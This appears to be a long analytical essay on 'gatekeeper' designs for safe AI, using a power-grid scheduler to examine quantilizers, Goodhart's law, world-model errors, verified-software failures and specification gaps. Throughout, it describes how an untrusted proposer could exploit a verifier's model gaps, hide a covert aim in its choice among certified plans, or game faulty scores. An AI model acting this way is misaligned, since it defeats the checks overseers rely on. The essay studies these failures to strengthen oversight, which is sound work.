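Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to maximizing. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer chooses at random from the top few per cent of some distribution of actions, ranked by expected utility. The distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. For the grid, a 10% quantilizer could in effect take a hundred schedules that experienced operators might write, rank them by cost and run one of the cheapest ten at random.

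This limits how far its behaviour can depart from the operators'. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out the proof that a quantilizer using the top fraction q can't choose any action more than 1/q times as often as the original distribution would. If the operators' schedules are harmful at rate b, the quantilizer's are harmful at a rate of at most b/q.

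The arithmetic is the same as for b/p, because a gate and a quantilizer both keep part of a distribution, and in the worst case that part contains all the harm. But a quantilizer then picks at random from the part it keeps, so the bound applies to the action it takes. A gate leaves that choice to the proposer, and the bound no longer applies if the proposer picks the highest-scoring plan.

A gate and a quantilizer can work together. In the million-plan example, a 10% quantilizer without a gate picks from the top 100,000 plans, half of which are harmful. If it picks from the top 10% of the certified set instead, 10 of its 1,000 options are harmful, a risk of 1%. The risk rises to 10% if it picks from the top 1%, and to 100% if it picks from the top 0.1%.

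Taylor's guarantee applies to costs that the score leaves out, provided that the original distribution keeps those costs low on average. Carey shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on hidden benefits. Suppose half of the human demonstrations have a hidden benefit of 100 and half a hidden cost of 100. These average to zero, but the half with the highest scores may be the costly half. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and costs can both be arbitrarily large, only straightforward imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee.

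Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores. In one task, a robot was supposed to hop forwards but earned its score by leaning forwards. Agents trained to maximize the faulty scores exploited them in all three tasks and did badly at what the designer wanted. The quantilizers did better than these agents in every task. A 1% quantilizer also clearly beat simple imitation of human play at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task to meet the conditions of the guarantee. These small experiments suggest that limiting the search prevents the worst exploitation, but they are weaker evidence that it works much better than imitating people.

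Ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI, and the bound suggests one reason. If a 10% quantilizer makes ten decisions in a row, a harmful sequence of actions can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the original distribution. Another weakness is that the method needs a distribution people have reason to trust. An untrusted proposer can't supply one, because it could fill the distribution with plans of its own choosing. A trusted program would have to sample the plans instead, and the operator would then lose much of the benefit of a powerful proposer.

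### Choosing among certified plans

A gate's designers still have to decide which of the certified plans runs. The same 10,000 certified plans give very different risks under different rules:

| Rule | Chance that a harmful plan runs |
|---|---|
| Run the highest-scoring certified plan | 100% |
| Run the first accepted plan, submitted in random order | 0.1% |
| Run the first accepted plan, submitted from best to worst | 100% |
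| Run a certified plan drawn at random | 0.1% |
| Run the first plan to reach a target that 1,000 certified plans reach, in random order | 1% |

If a system runs the first plan the gate accepts, how strongly it optimizes depends on the order in which plans are submitted. A proposer that ranks its plans privately and submits the best first gets the same result as a maximizer. The gate receives a single plan with a valid certificate, which doesn't show how many other plans the proposer considered.

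A random draw by a trusted program avoids this problem as long as most certified plans are acceptable. Joe Collman, in a reply to davidad, doubts that most ways of avoiding catastrophe according to a specification would be desirable. If Collman is right, random draws from the certified set would usually go badly, and finding the few good plans would require the proposer's search. A quantilizer addresses this by drawing from a distribution based on human behaviour, where most actions are at least ordinary.

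The original design in davidad's post included some randomness, but for a different kind of rule. A "bargaining solver" would calculate how much each stakeholder gains from each policy and choose a Pareto-optimal compromise, where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. It would randomize using a public source of random numbers. This rule still picks from the best available policies, so its randomness wouldn't protect against harmful plans that score well for everyone.

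The remaining option is to give the system a bounded task and stop when the task is done. The operator might ask for any certified schedule that costs less than £2 million and accept the first one. If half of the certified plans meet the target, random search carries a risk of 0.2%. If only 100 plans meet it, the risk rises to 10%. An easy target therefore works much like a generous quantilizer. But every plan that meets the target counts as equally good, so nothing stops the proposer from submitting the most extreme one. MIRI points out that an agent that only has to do well enough might even build a maximizer, since this can be a very effective way to do well enough.

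A time limit restricts the policy after it starts running. In davidad's comments, the main agent runs for a matter of days before human operators decide whether to deploy it again, and it delegates most work to narrower agents with much shorter limits. Collman objects that an objective with a time limit may not cover what happens afterwards. An agent with three days to cut costs has no reason to protect a transformer that will fail on day four, unless the specification also covers the grid's condition when the agent stops.

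### What a fully satisfiable specification relieves

To relieve optimisation pressure, Dalrymple and colleagues exclude unbounded measures of how good the world is from safety specifications. If a specification rewarded every additional unit of stored energy, a system could never finish satisfying it and might keep buying batteries long after extra ones had stopped making anyone safer.

An upper limit on the measure isn't enough by itself. The probability of avoiding a blackout can't exceed 100%, but a system told to maximize it can always use more resources to get from 99.99% to 99.999%. A threshold solves this because any risk below it counts as equally acceptable. In a 2022 post, davidad similarly hoped for a set of safety features whose best possible value is zero, and which a system could feasibly hold at zero.

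The gate does not remove the proposer's incentive to save money. In the million-plan example, all 10,000 certified plans fully satisfy the specification, but the proposer still ranks the ten harmful ones highest because they save the most money.

The useful part of the task must also have an end point to relieve the pressure on the whole search. For the grid, this might mean meeting demand for six hours within a fixed budget, with no reward for further savings. davidad gives an example of a valuable task that people could probably specify without paralysing the system: building robots that install solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures. An operator could give this task an end point by ordering a fixed number of panels. An operator that competes on price may find it harder to stop looking for savings.

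### Would success need a milder kind of optimization?

The commenter on davidad's post who wrote about "adversarial pressure" was considering a toy task in which an AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, without any other large effect on the world. An untrusted system searches for a policy and a proof that the policy does this with fairly high probability under every model in a credal set. The hope is that at least one model in the set predicts the harm from each dangerous policy, so the worst-case check would reject it.

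The commenter thought much of the difficulty lay in choosing the credal set, which has to be wide enough to expose every dangerous policy but narrow enough that some useful policy still passes. The commenter hoped for a small worked example in which every policy that passes would perform "some new breed of optimization", milder than known alternatives such as satisficing (settling for any option that is good enough).

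This remark is about the policy that runs, which needn't resemble the search that found it. A policy keeps making choices after the gate approves it, and the commenter expected the strawberry policy to be a highly capable AI itself. A strict ban on side effects could exclude policies that pursue strawberries by every available means and allow those that finish the job and shut down. A gate could therefore lead to mild behaviour even if the proposer searched as hard as it could, provided the proof covers everything the policy might do.

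This possibility doesn't arise for fixed schedules, because a schedule makes no further choices. If no harmful schedule can pass the gate, the proposer's search needs no limit, but if some can pass, the gate does not steer the proposer toward harmless ones. The commenter's small example would therefore need to show that the credal set excludes harmful policies even when a strong optimizer searches for exceptions. The commenter allowed that such a theorem might still be useful even if it couldn't withstand a superintelligent adversary.

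### Which version of Goodhart's law applies?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimization can break the link between a measure and a goal. In its basic model, which resembles a gate, a regulator can't observe the true goal, so it permits only states whose measured value M is at least a threshold c. For a gate, M would be the certified probability of avoiding a violation and c would be 1 − δ. The gated proposer also maximizes its own score among the permitted states.

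**Regressional Goodhart** occurs because an imperfect measure contains noise, so a plan with a very high M usually scores that high partly because of a lucky error. If the true value and the error have identical bell curves centred on zero, a plan that measures 4 has an expected true value of only 2. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that it is the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. A gate's threshold also helps, since the proposer gains nothing from raising M above c. But the proposer can still benefit from errors that make a plan look cheaper.

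**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimization reaches unusual states where the relationship between the proxy and the goal breaks down. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. A grid model fitted to ordinary schedules may similarly be wrong about a schedule that switches every battery on and off each minute. This variant fits the million-plan example best if the proposer optimizes only for saving money, because the harmful plans are rare and have extreme scores. *Embedded Agency* notes that typical outputs avoid the problem, while optimizing too hard produces atypical ones. A gate excludes some unusual plans but, unlike a quantilizer, doesn't favour typical ones among those that pass. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* presents quantilizers as a response to this variant and gives an efficient algorithm for problems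 with finitely many states, which suggests that computing power isn't the main obstacle.

**Causal Goodhart** occurs when an action changes the relationship that a measure depends on. Wind speeds may show where to build windmills, but enough windmills will slow the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies optimization against a learned score, gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because they contain more information, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. A gate has an advantage because its world model has to predict the effects of actions, not just record past correlations. It loses this advantage if the model treats something as fixed that the plan will change, such as how battery owners respond to prices.

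**Adversarial Goodhart** requires another agent with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a case in which an agent knows how the regulator will select and prepares the options accordingly. Suppose each plan either serves the proposer's hidden aim (+1) or works against it (−1), and the gate either overrates the plan (+1) or underrates it (−1). The proposer submits only plans for which the product is +1. Half of these serve its aim and are overrated, and half work against it and are underrated, so on average the submissions don't favour the proposer. But the gate tends to pass plans it overrates, so its own selection yields plans that mostly serve the hidden aim, even though no proof is false.

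This possibility limits what an operator can learn from trials with weaker proposers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial behaviour out of its results because the models of 2022 weren't capable of it, and warned that its trends might break down once models became capable. If an operator measures a miss rate of one in 5,000 on plans from a proposer that doesn't look for the gate's errors, the rate could be far higher for a proposer that does.

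## Can a plan exploit what the world model leaves out?

A plan can exploit an error in the world model if the error makes the plan look safer than it is and the proposer's objective favors that plan. The proposer doesn't have to detect the error. In the earlier cable example, the faulty impedance record makes the line to the solar farms seem to have spare capacity, and a scheduler that cuts costs will use that apparent capacity. A human operator who runs the line at half its limit may never encounter the mistake, but a scheduler that uses all the certified capacity will encounter it the first time solar output is high.

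Adversarial pressure on a theorem, the worry raised in the comment on davidad's 2022 post, can arise this way without an adversary. The theorem is that the plan is safe in every world the model allows, and search cannot make a true theorem false. But the theorem is useful only if the real world is one of those worlds. The search favours plans that score well, including those that score well only because the model excludes the real world.

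A proposer that understands the world better than the people who built the model could also deliberately look for the model's errors. davidad acknowledged in the same discussion that an AI might deduce how reality must differ from the best available theory, but he expected few such holes in physics because existing data leave most open questions undecided. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by a co-author of the 2024 paper, limits the approach to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Neither point helps with the cable, because its true impedance isn't new physics and a proposer with access to old meter readings might work it out.

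### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks its advocates claim too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says of the safety problem that the 2024 proposal has "just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing possible dangers and asking directly why each would or wouldn't occur.

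Hatfield-Dodds also points out that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. This matters if the plan is itself a neural network that will control the grid, but not if the gate is checking a schedule.

In a longer objection, which Ammann quotes and answers, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to prove things about real objects. Even with such rules, he adds, people would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which can be harder to collect than the model is to write. One of his examples is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a formal guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee about the landing.

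Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right even if nobody knows the exact temperature. It also doesn't need complete starting conditions, as long as it allows for every condition that might hold. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything the real system could do and some things the system couldn't.

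Hatfield-Dodds describes a proposal to verify that synthetic DNA is safe for humans as a request for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson thinks that precisely predicting a virus's effects would require simulating the whole body. Ammann proposes a narrower check, on whether any protein the virus codes for could get it into a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect people, so nobody has to predict how ill it would make them. This check is much simpler than simulating a body, but it covers only harm through infection. Ammann acknowledges that it would also reject some helpful gene therapies, and that the wider defence system around it is too hard to build with current capabilities.

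Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks testing avoids the problem, but it isn't evidence that any particular model is good enough. An explicit model also gives the proposer a fixed target to exploit, and the operator can't easily hide the model because the proposer needs it to write its proofs.

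They also argue that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But an AI carrying out a harmful plan needs to predict accurately only how that plan will unfold, and it can correct mistakes along the way. The gate's model must be right about every plan the gate certifies, and people must be able to audit it. An AI might therefore know enough to cause harm long before anyone has a model good enough to prevent it.

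### Must the model know every undiscovered software flaw?

A reader of davidad's plan asked whether the world model would have to contain every "zero-day", a software flaw its makers don't yet know about. Suppose the scheduler sends instructions to thousands of batteries over the internet, and a server that relays them has a flaw triggered by an unusual sequence of harmless-looking requests. If the model includes only the server's documented behavior, the gate may certify a plan that triggers the flaw.

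The world model can account for the flaw without describing it by allowing the server to do anything its connections permit. The plan then has to be safe in every case. It may pass if the server can only display weather forecasts, but the gate rejects it if the server can switch off a substation, even if the server has no flaw.

This would exclude most plans that use ordinary software to control anything important. To make those plans acceptable, the operator has to isolate the software or replace it with verified software. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, favours replacing it. He responds to Dickson that engineers don't need to prove things about arbitrary existing systems, because they can design new ones whose safety is provable. He accepts that the transition would be very difficult. Until it is complete, a strict gate would block plans that depend on the old equipment.

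### Why a low average error rate isn't enough

Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for model error, (1 − ε)^n, multiplies together the chances that the model is right at each of n steps, given that it was right at all the earlier ones. With one step per hour, it gives these lower limits on the chance that a certified plan is safe in reality:

| Error rate per hour (ε) | Six hours | Thirty days | One year |
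|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 0.07% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 99.4% | 49% | 0.02% |
| 0.01% | 99.94% | 93% | 42% |
| 0.001% | 99.994% | 99.3% | 92% |

The true chance of safety may be much higher, because many model errors are harmless. Predicting too high a voltage, for example, only makes the gate stricter. But the formula supports a very strict guarantee only if ε is tiny. To keep the risk from model error below one in a million over six hours, ε must be below about one in six million per hour. That is one error in roughly 680 years, so a single grid's records could never confirm it. The operator would need other evidence, such as well-established physics or a wide safety margin.

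Strong search creates a further problem, because ε has to hold in the states that the chosen plan reaches, not just on average. Suppose the operator compares the model with a million hours of records from many local lines and finds that it was wrong in 1,000 of those hours. Using the average error rate of 0.1% as ε gives a six-hour schedule at least a 99.4% chance of safety. But all 1,000 errors may have occurred in strong sunshine on lines with badly recorded cables. If the scheduler picks a plan that keeps such a line at its limit for six sunny hours, the model is wrong at every step, and the formula's lower bound on the chance of safety is zero.

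In less extreme cases, the plan meets the error-prone conditions up to k times as often as the records did. The error rate per step can then be as high as kε:

| Times as often as in the records (k) | Error rate per hour | Lower limit on safety over six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 1% | 94% |
| 100 | 10% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0 |

A quantilizer, which picks at random from the best of the operators' schedules, limits this shift. If it uses the top 10%, no course of events becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the operators, so the chance of a model error during the six hours is at most about 6%. A gate sets no such limit, so the formula covers every plan the gate might certify only if ε is an upper limit on the error rate in every state those plans could reach. Testing the model on past schedules can't establish this, because some of those plans have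 never been run.

### What the replies cost in refused plans

Proponents of the gate can deal with model error in several ways, but each makes the gate reject some safe plans.

A wider credal set that included the true impedance would expose the danger in the cable example, where the modelled voltage is 1.04 times nominal and the true voltage is 1.07 times nominal. If the voltage would be nominal without the solar power and rises in proportion to exports and impedance, the true impedance is 75% higher than the recorded value. A gate that allows for such an error on every line has to limit the modelled rise to about 2.9% instead of 5%, which cuts the permitted exports by 43% even on lines with accurate records. Measuring the cables might well cost less than losing those exports.

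A wider range also can't help if the model leaves out the relevant quantity. If the model contains only voltages, no choice of impedance will reveal that a cable joint is about to overheat.

A worst-case model of human behaviour can require much more power than people are likely to use. Suppose 100,000 households each have a 2-kilowatt kettle, and on average 1% of the kettles are on. If households act independently, the operator can allow for 1,160 kettles, about five standard deviations above the average of 1,000, which requires 2.3 megawatts. If the model allows any combination of kettles to be on, including all of them, the operator needs 200 megawatts, and the gate refuses every schedule that provides less.

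Ammann accepts that the approach suits only problems where individual actions average out. Whether they do can depend on the plan. If a schedule tells every household at once that electricity will be cheap for the next ten minutes, their choices are no longer independent. A model that assumes independence would then understate demand when the plan has raised it.

**Refusal outside the model's domain.** Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification forbid any move beyond the conditions where the underlying theories are known to be accurate. Omohundro is confident this can work for fundamental physics, which predicts everyday events very accurately at energies below about 100 billion electronvolts. People could calculate how much time and energy an AI would need to go beyond that range. Critics in the same discussion replied that nobody can calculate how large systems behave from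 the fundamental laws alone, so engineers rely on approximations checked by measurement.

In practice, the gate would therefore limit grid plans to the ranges engineers have measured. If no battery in the records charges and discharges more than four times a day, the gate would refuse a schedule that switches batteries every minute, even if it is safe and cheap. Yet people often use a powerful proposer to find untried plans. The limit also applies only to quantities in the model, so a plan can stay within every modelled range and still affect an omitted quantity in an unprecedented way.

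Ammann describes a variant of monitoring with a backup policy, called a black-box simplex architecture, in which the gate checks over a short horizon, at least two steps ahead, that the backup could still bring the system to safety. The gate doesn't have to prove that the main controller will always be safe. In the earlier reserve example, the backup needs at least 5 units of stored energy to meet the risk limit, so the gate would reject a schedule that drops to 3 units for an hour, even if an energy delivery is certain to follow. The check also relies on a model of what the backup can do, and an error in that model could make both controllers fail at once.

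One of Ammann's replies concerns an AI that hides a harmful effect in its choice among acceptable solutions. If 1,024 schedules are certified, the AI has ten bits of freedom, enough to pick the one that serves a hidden aim. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only acceptable one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which leaves it at most one bit. If this is too strict, the gate could limit the number of bits instead.

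A uniqueness requirement rules out any task with several good solutions, unless the operator adds conditions until only one solution qualifies. The obvious condition is that the schedule must be the cheapest certified one. In the earlier million-plan example, however, that schedule is harmful, and both an honest proposer and a deceptive one would submit it with a valid proof that it is the cheapest. Uniqueness therefore limits a proposer's ability to pursue hidden aims, but it does not prevent harm when the plan that best meets the stated aim exploits a model error.

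### A verified helicopter under attack

Engineers have already tested verified systems by attacking them. The best-known case is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, a team of attackers took over a small quadcopter at the start of the programme. Researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code using formal methods and divided the software on its main computer into separate partitions, after which the attackers couldn't get in.

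The programme then moved to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. The attackers quickly took over the entire system, which Boeing's engineers had thought was immune to cyberattack. After the researchers secured it, the attackers had six weeks to try again and failed. DARPA then gave them control of the partition that ran the camera, and they still couldn't reach anything else. They failed again while the helicopter was flying with two test pilots on board. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes an autonomous flight in February 2017, during which the safety pilot did not touch the controls.

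Much of this protection came from seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access) with a formal proof that it keeps separate programs from interfering with one another. Fisher explains in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the researchers didn't have to rebuild all the software, because they could isolate code that wasn't critical for security. The proof didn't need to anticipate the camera software's flaws, because it allowed for any behavior by that software. As with the unknown server flaw, the protection came from limiting what the software could reach.

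HACMS is good evidence that a proof can withstand a determined search for gaps if the proof assumes very little about the untrusted part. It is weaker evidence about a gate for powerful AI, because six weeks of human effort is a modest test compared with the search such an AI could run, and because the proofs were about software, whose behaviour is far easier to model than a power grid's.

The proofs also left out some dangers. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, point out that HACMS protected drones against malformed commands but not against valid commands that cause harm. For example, some flight software will open a parachute while the aircraft is still climbing, because it doesn't check whether the moment is suitable. Other software checks each setting against its own permitted range, even though the safe range for one setting depends on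 the others. One of the proved properties Fisher lists for HACMS is that the vehicle would act on authenticated messages. If an attacker controls the ground station, this property ensures that the vehicle acts on the harmful commands too.

This is partly a specification gap, since the HACMS properties didn't cover the safety of the flight itself. Amorim and colleagues added a monitor that checks each command against rules about when and how it may be used. An attacker who controls the drone's operating system could bypass the monitor, so they used seL4 to protect it. They showed in three simulated cases how the monitor and seL4 together block such attacks. People still have to write the rules and think of the harmful combinations in advance.

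### Where verified software fails

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers. They found 16, none of them in the verified protocols. Such protocols are hard to get right, and even mature unverified systems have many bugs in theirs.

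Eleven of the 16 bugs involved the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. One system crashed when only part of a request arrived, because its code relied on requests arriving whole. Another relied on reliable delivery but sent data by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A third bug appeared when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof didn't cover the memory needed to catch up. These are all model gaps, since each proof was correct for a world that differed slightly from the real one. The system with the fewest unverified components had no shim-layer bugs.

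Three other bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make the tools approve incorrect programs. The last two bugs were in the specifications. In one case, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of a program to disable its protection against duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports a similar pattern in a verified compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The compiler has had far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers, and those people found were in its specification and the parts its developers trusted without verifying. Most were in the last stage, which prints the final instructions.

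The errors Fonseca and colleagues studied were concentrated in typically a few hundred lines of code. The team built a testing toolkit for those parts that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. A gate's builders could likewise focus on the parts that connect the model to the world, such as meter readings, equipment records and the program that turns a schedule into commands. However, few of these bugs gave anyone a reason to trigger them, whereas if an error in a grid model makes a dangerous schedule look cheap, the proposer's ordinary search leads towards that schedule.

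### Networks built to mislead a verifier

Researchers have deliberately built things that pass a neural-network verifier's check when they should fail it. These verifiers try to prove, for example, that no small change to an image will alter how a network classifies it. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to show that two verifiers could approve false claims.

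Later work found more false approvals. In a 2023 competition, one verifier appeared to prove every claim in a set of problems for which no entrant could find a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that this result was unsound because of how the verifier used an external solver. To catch such mistakes, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples that standard attacks don't find. Their test exposed bugs in three leading verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the next year's competition included a version of this test. Every claim in that version is false, so a verifier that reports a proof probably has a bug.

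A certificate with a small, trusted checker guards against such bugs, but not against the problem described in *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), which can arise even when the proof is correct. Verifiers usually analyse a network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but computers round. In one common number format, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can come out as 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes out as 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers, which varies with the hardware and sometimes from run to run.

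Szász and colleagues built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but change their behaviour in a particular computing environment, and every verifier they tested could be misled. They knew what the verifier's model left out and hid the harmful behaviour there, which is close to what a deceptive proposer might do to a gate. The attack required detailed knowledge of the environment, so keeping the hardware secret might make it harder. Verifying the computation that actually runs, including its rounding and every possible order of operations, would be more dependable. They argue that this is much harder computationally, though arithmetic with a fixed number of decimal places and a known limit on rounding error may make it feasible. A gate that required such proofs today would have to reject most neural-network controllers, including many that would work well.

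## Can a plan satisfy the specification and still do harm?

Suppose the grid operator has a perfect world model, with every cable's true impedance, every undiscovered software flaw and the correct probabilities. A certified plan then meets the safety specification in the real world as well as in the model. It can still do harm, because people care about more than any specification contains. For example, the earlier schedule that disconnects the same rural district every evening would still run.

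### Harm compared with doing nothing

A limit on the chance that anybody gets hurt may be impossible to meet, because people sometimes get hurt whatever the AI does. If a resident has a 1% chance of being injured in a fall during any six hours, a gate with a 0.1% limit on injuries will refuse every plan. Dalrymple's example specification for ARIA's programme therefore limits the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

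Each case in this comparison fixes everything the plan leaves open, such as the weather, equipment faults and people's choices. The world model then works out two histories, one in which the plan runs and one in which the AI does nothing. The AI has harmed a person if that person gets hurt in the first history but not in the second. With a threshold δ and a credal set C, one way to write the rule is:

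P(someone gets hurt under the plan who would have been unhurt if the AI did nothing) ≤ δ for every P in C.

Suppose a resident gets hurt in 10 of 1,000 equally likely cases if the AI does nothing. Under a plan that keeps the street lights brighter, the resident gets hurt in 6 cases: 4 of the original 10 and 2 new ones. The resident's total risk falls from 1% to 0.6%, but the probability that the AI causes harm is 0.2%, so a gate with a 0.1% limit rejects the plan. Under this rule, the six injuries the plan prevents don't offset the two it causes. This is strict, but it also stops a plan from hurting one resident to protect two others.

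Assuming a perfect model is an especially large assumption here. Two models could both give the resident a 1% risk of injury without the plan and 0.6% with it, or 10 and 6 injuries in 1,000 evenings. In one model, all 6 injuries happen on evenings when the resident would have been injured anyway, so the AI does no harm. In the other, all 6 happen on evenings that would have been safe without the plan, so the AI's harm is 0.6%. No experiment on the resident can tell these models apart, because the same evening can't be observed both with and without the plan. Engineers have to argue from the mechanism instead, for example by tracing which cable feeds which street light.

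### Unlisted harms and imperfect stand-ins

The injury specification permits anything that isn't an injury. A schedule could bankrupt a small supplier, kill the fish below a hydroelectric dam or spoil the food in ten thousand freezers without injuring anyone. The operator can add each of these harms to the specification, but only after thinking of it, and a thorough search may find a schedule that causes one before then.

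"Injury" also needs a definition that a computer can evaluate. Suppose the operator counts hospital admissions during the six hours. A schedule that cuts power to mobile phone masts would stop people from calling ambulances, so admissions would fall while injuries rose. The perfect model would predict those injuries, but the formula counts only admissions. This is Goodhart's law applied to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that harm is vague even before anyone formalises it, since people disagree about whether certain cases count as harm.

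A threshold doesn't remove this problem, because the proposer still searches for the cheapest way to meet the threshold. If proper precautions cost £50,000 and switching off the masts costs £500, it will switch off the masts.

The operator could try to learn the definition of harm from people's past decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data don't identify a single underlying set of preferences. If every overloaded cable in the records led to complaints, the records fit "avoid overloads" and "avoid complaints" equally well. Only the first rule forbids a plan that overloads a cable where nobody lives, and the operator can't tell from the records which rule is right.

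### Harm after the certificate expires

Suppose a cheap schedule runs diesel generators beside a block of flats. The plan passes because nobody falls ill within the six hours the specification covers, but years of such schedules may cause lung disease. A perfect model could predict the disease if the specification covered a long enough period.

With the injury specification, however, a long horizon would make the gate refuse every schedule. Any schedule slightly changes when people leave home and which cars meet at which junctions. Over twenty years, some of the people who have accidents will almost certainly be people who would not have had them otherwise. The probability that someone gets hurt who would have been unhurt if the AI did nothing is then close to 100%, even if the schedule leaves the number of accidents unchanged.

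The operator could compare total injuries instead, but would then lose the protection for individuals. The operator could also keep the short horizon and restrict the plan's end state, for example by limiting the exhaust fumes each resident has breathed. This works for delayed harms with a known early sign, but somebody again has to list those signs.

### What counts as doing nothing?

An AI that controls a power grid can do nothing in several ways. It can send no instructions, so that power stations stop and the lights go out. It can leave the previous schedule running or hand control to human operators.

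The definition of "doing nothing" can reverse the gate's decision. Suppose a blackout would injure 200 people who depend on medical equipment at home, and a cheap schedule cuts off power to their homes. If doing nothing means a blackout, the schedule causes no harm by the specification's measure, because the same people would have been hurt anyway. But if it means that human operators take over and keep the homes supplied, the schedule harms 200 people.

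The baseline can also get worse over time. After ten years of AI scheduling, the operator may have no staff left who can run the grid by hand, so the human baseline would include long blackouts. The same specification would then permit more harm than it did at first. A schedule that makes the grid depend on constant AI adjustments may hurt nobody during the six hours it covers but still lower the standard for every later schedule. Comparing each plan with a fixed reference, such as how the grid ran before AI scheduling, would prevent this drift, but the reference becomes less relevant as the grid changes.

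davidad proposes a broader baseline in *A list of core AI safety problems*: the course of events in which no powerful AI system takes any action. A plan would incur a penalty for moving the world away from that course. davidad recognises that this could backfire, because an AI might take control of unrelated things to keep them on their predicted path. If the model predicts that a household will turn on its heating at six, the AI could force it to do so.

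The proposed remedy leaves human decisions undetermined in the model. Suppose the household might choose six or seven, and the model assigns no probabilities to the two options. Forcing six causes a divergence in the case where the household would have chosen seven, while leaving the household alone causes none in either case, so not interfering is the best policy. A commenter asked how davidad would define divergence, given that any useful action has butterfly effects. The definition would have to ignore those effects but still count deliberate interference, and the discussion didn't produce such a definition.

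### One hundred acceptable risks

A specification can also fail through repetition, because risk accumulates across successive certificates, as it did for the six-hour plans earlier. Suppose each plan carries a 1% risk of a violation, the most its specification allows, and the operator runs 100 plans whose outcomes are independent. Even though every plan satisfies its specification and the gate makes no mistake, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

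| Limit for each plan | 10 plans | 100 plans | One year of six-hour plans (1,460) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 77% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 14% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

These figures assume that each plan uses its full allowance, which is realistic if the proposer trades safety margin for savings. They also assume that the plans fail independently. The total risk could be as low as 1% if the same rare storm would ruin all 100 plans, or as high as 100% if no two plans could fail together.

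A limit on each plan's risk also encourages splitting risky plans into shorter ones. The gate would reject a six-hour manoeuvre with a 3% risk, but it might accept the same manoeuvre as three two-hour plans with a 1% risk each. The operator can prevent this by setting a yearly risk budget and having the gate subtract each plan's certified risk from it. The total risk then stays within the budget even if the plans' outcomes aren't independent. With a yearly budget of 1%, consecutive six-hour plans can have an average risk of only about 1 in 146,000. Once the budget runs out, only the backup policy can run, and its risk also counts toward the total.

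A risk budget for one grid doesn't limit the total risk to society. If 1,000 gated systems each ran one plan a day with a one-in-a-million risk, the chance of at least one violation within a year would be about 31%. The injury specification also treats a sprained wrist and a thousand deaths alike, because it limits the probability that anyone gets hurt, regardless of how many people do. Dalrymple and colleagues mention societal risk curves, which address both problems by setting how many events of each size society will accept per year. Such a curve could replace the single threshold, though people would still have to agree on it and divide the allowance among operators.

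### Ruling out catastrophe instead of defining the good

davidad's main answer to all this is to ask less of the specification. It should describe the absence of a catastrophe, plus perhaps a handful of limited tasks such as supplying clean water, and leave the rest of what people value to people. The aim is to buy time for the harder problem of giving AI systems good values.

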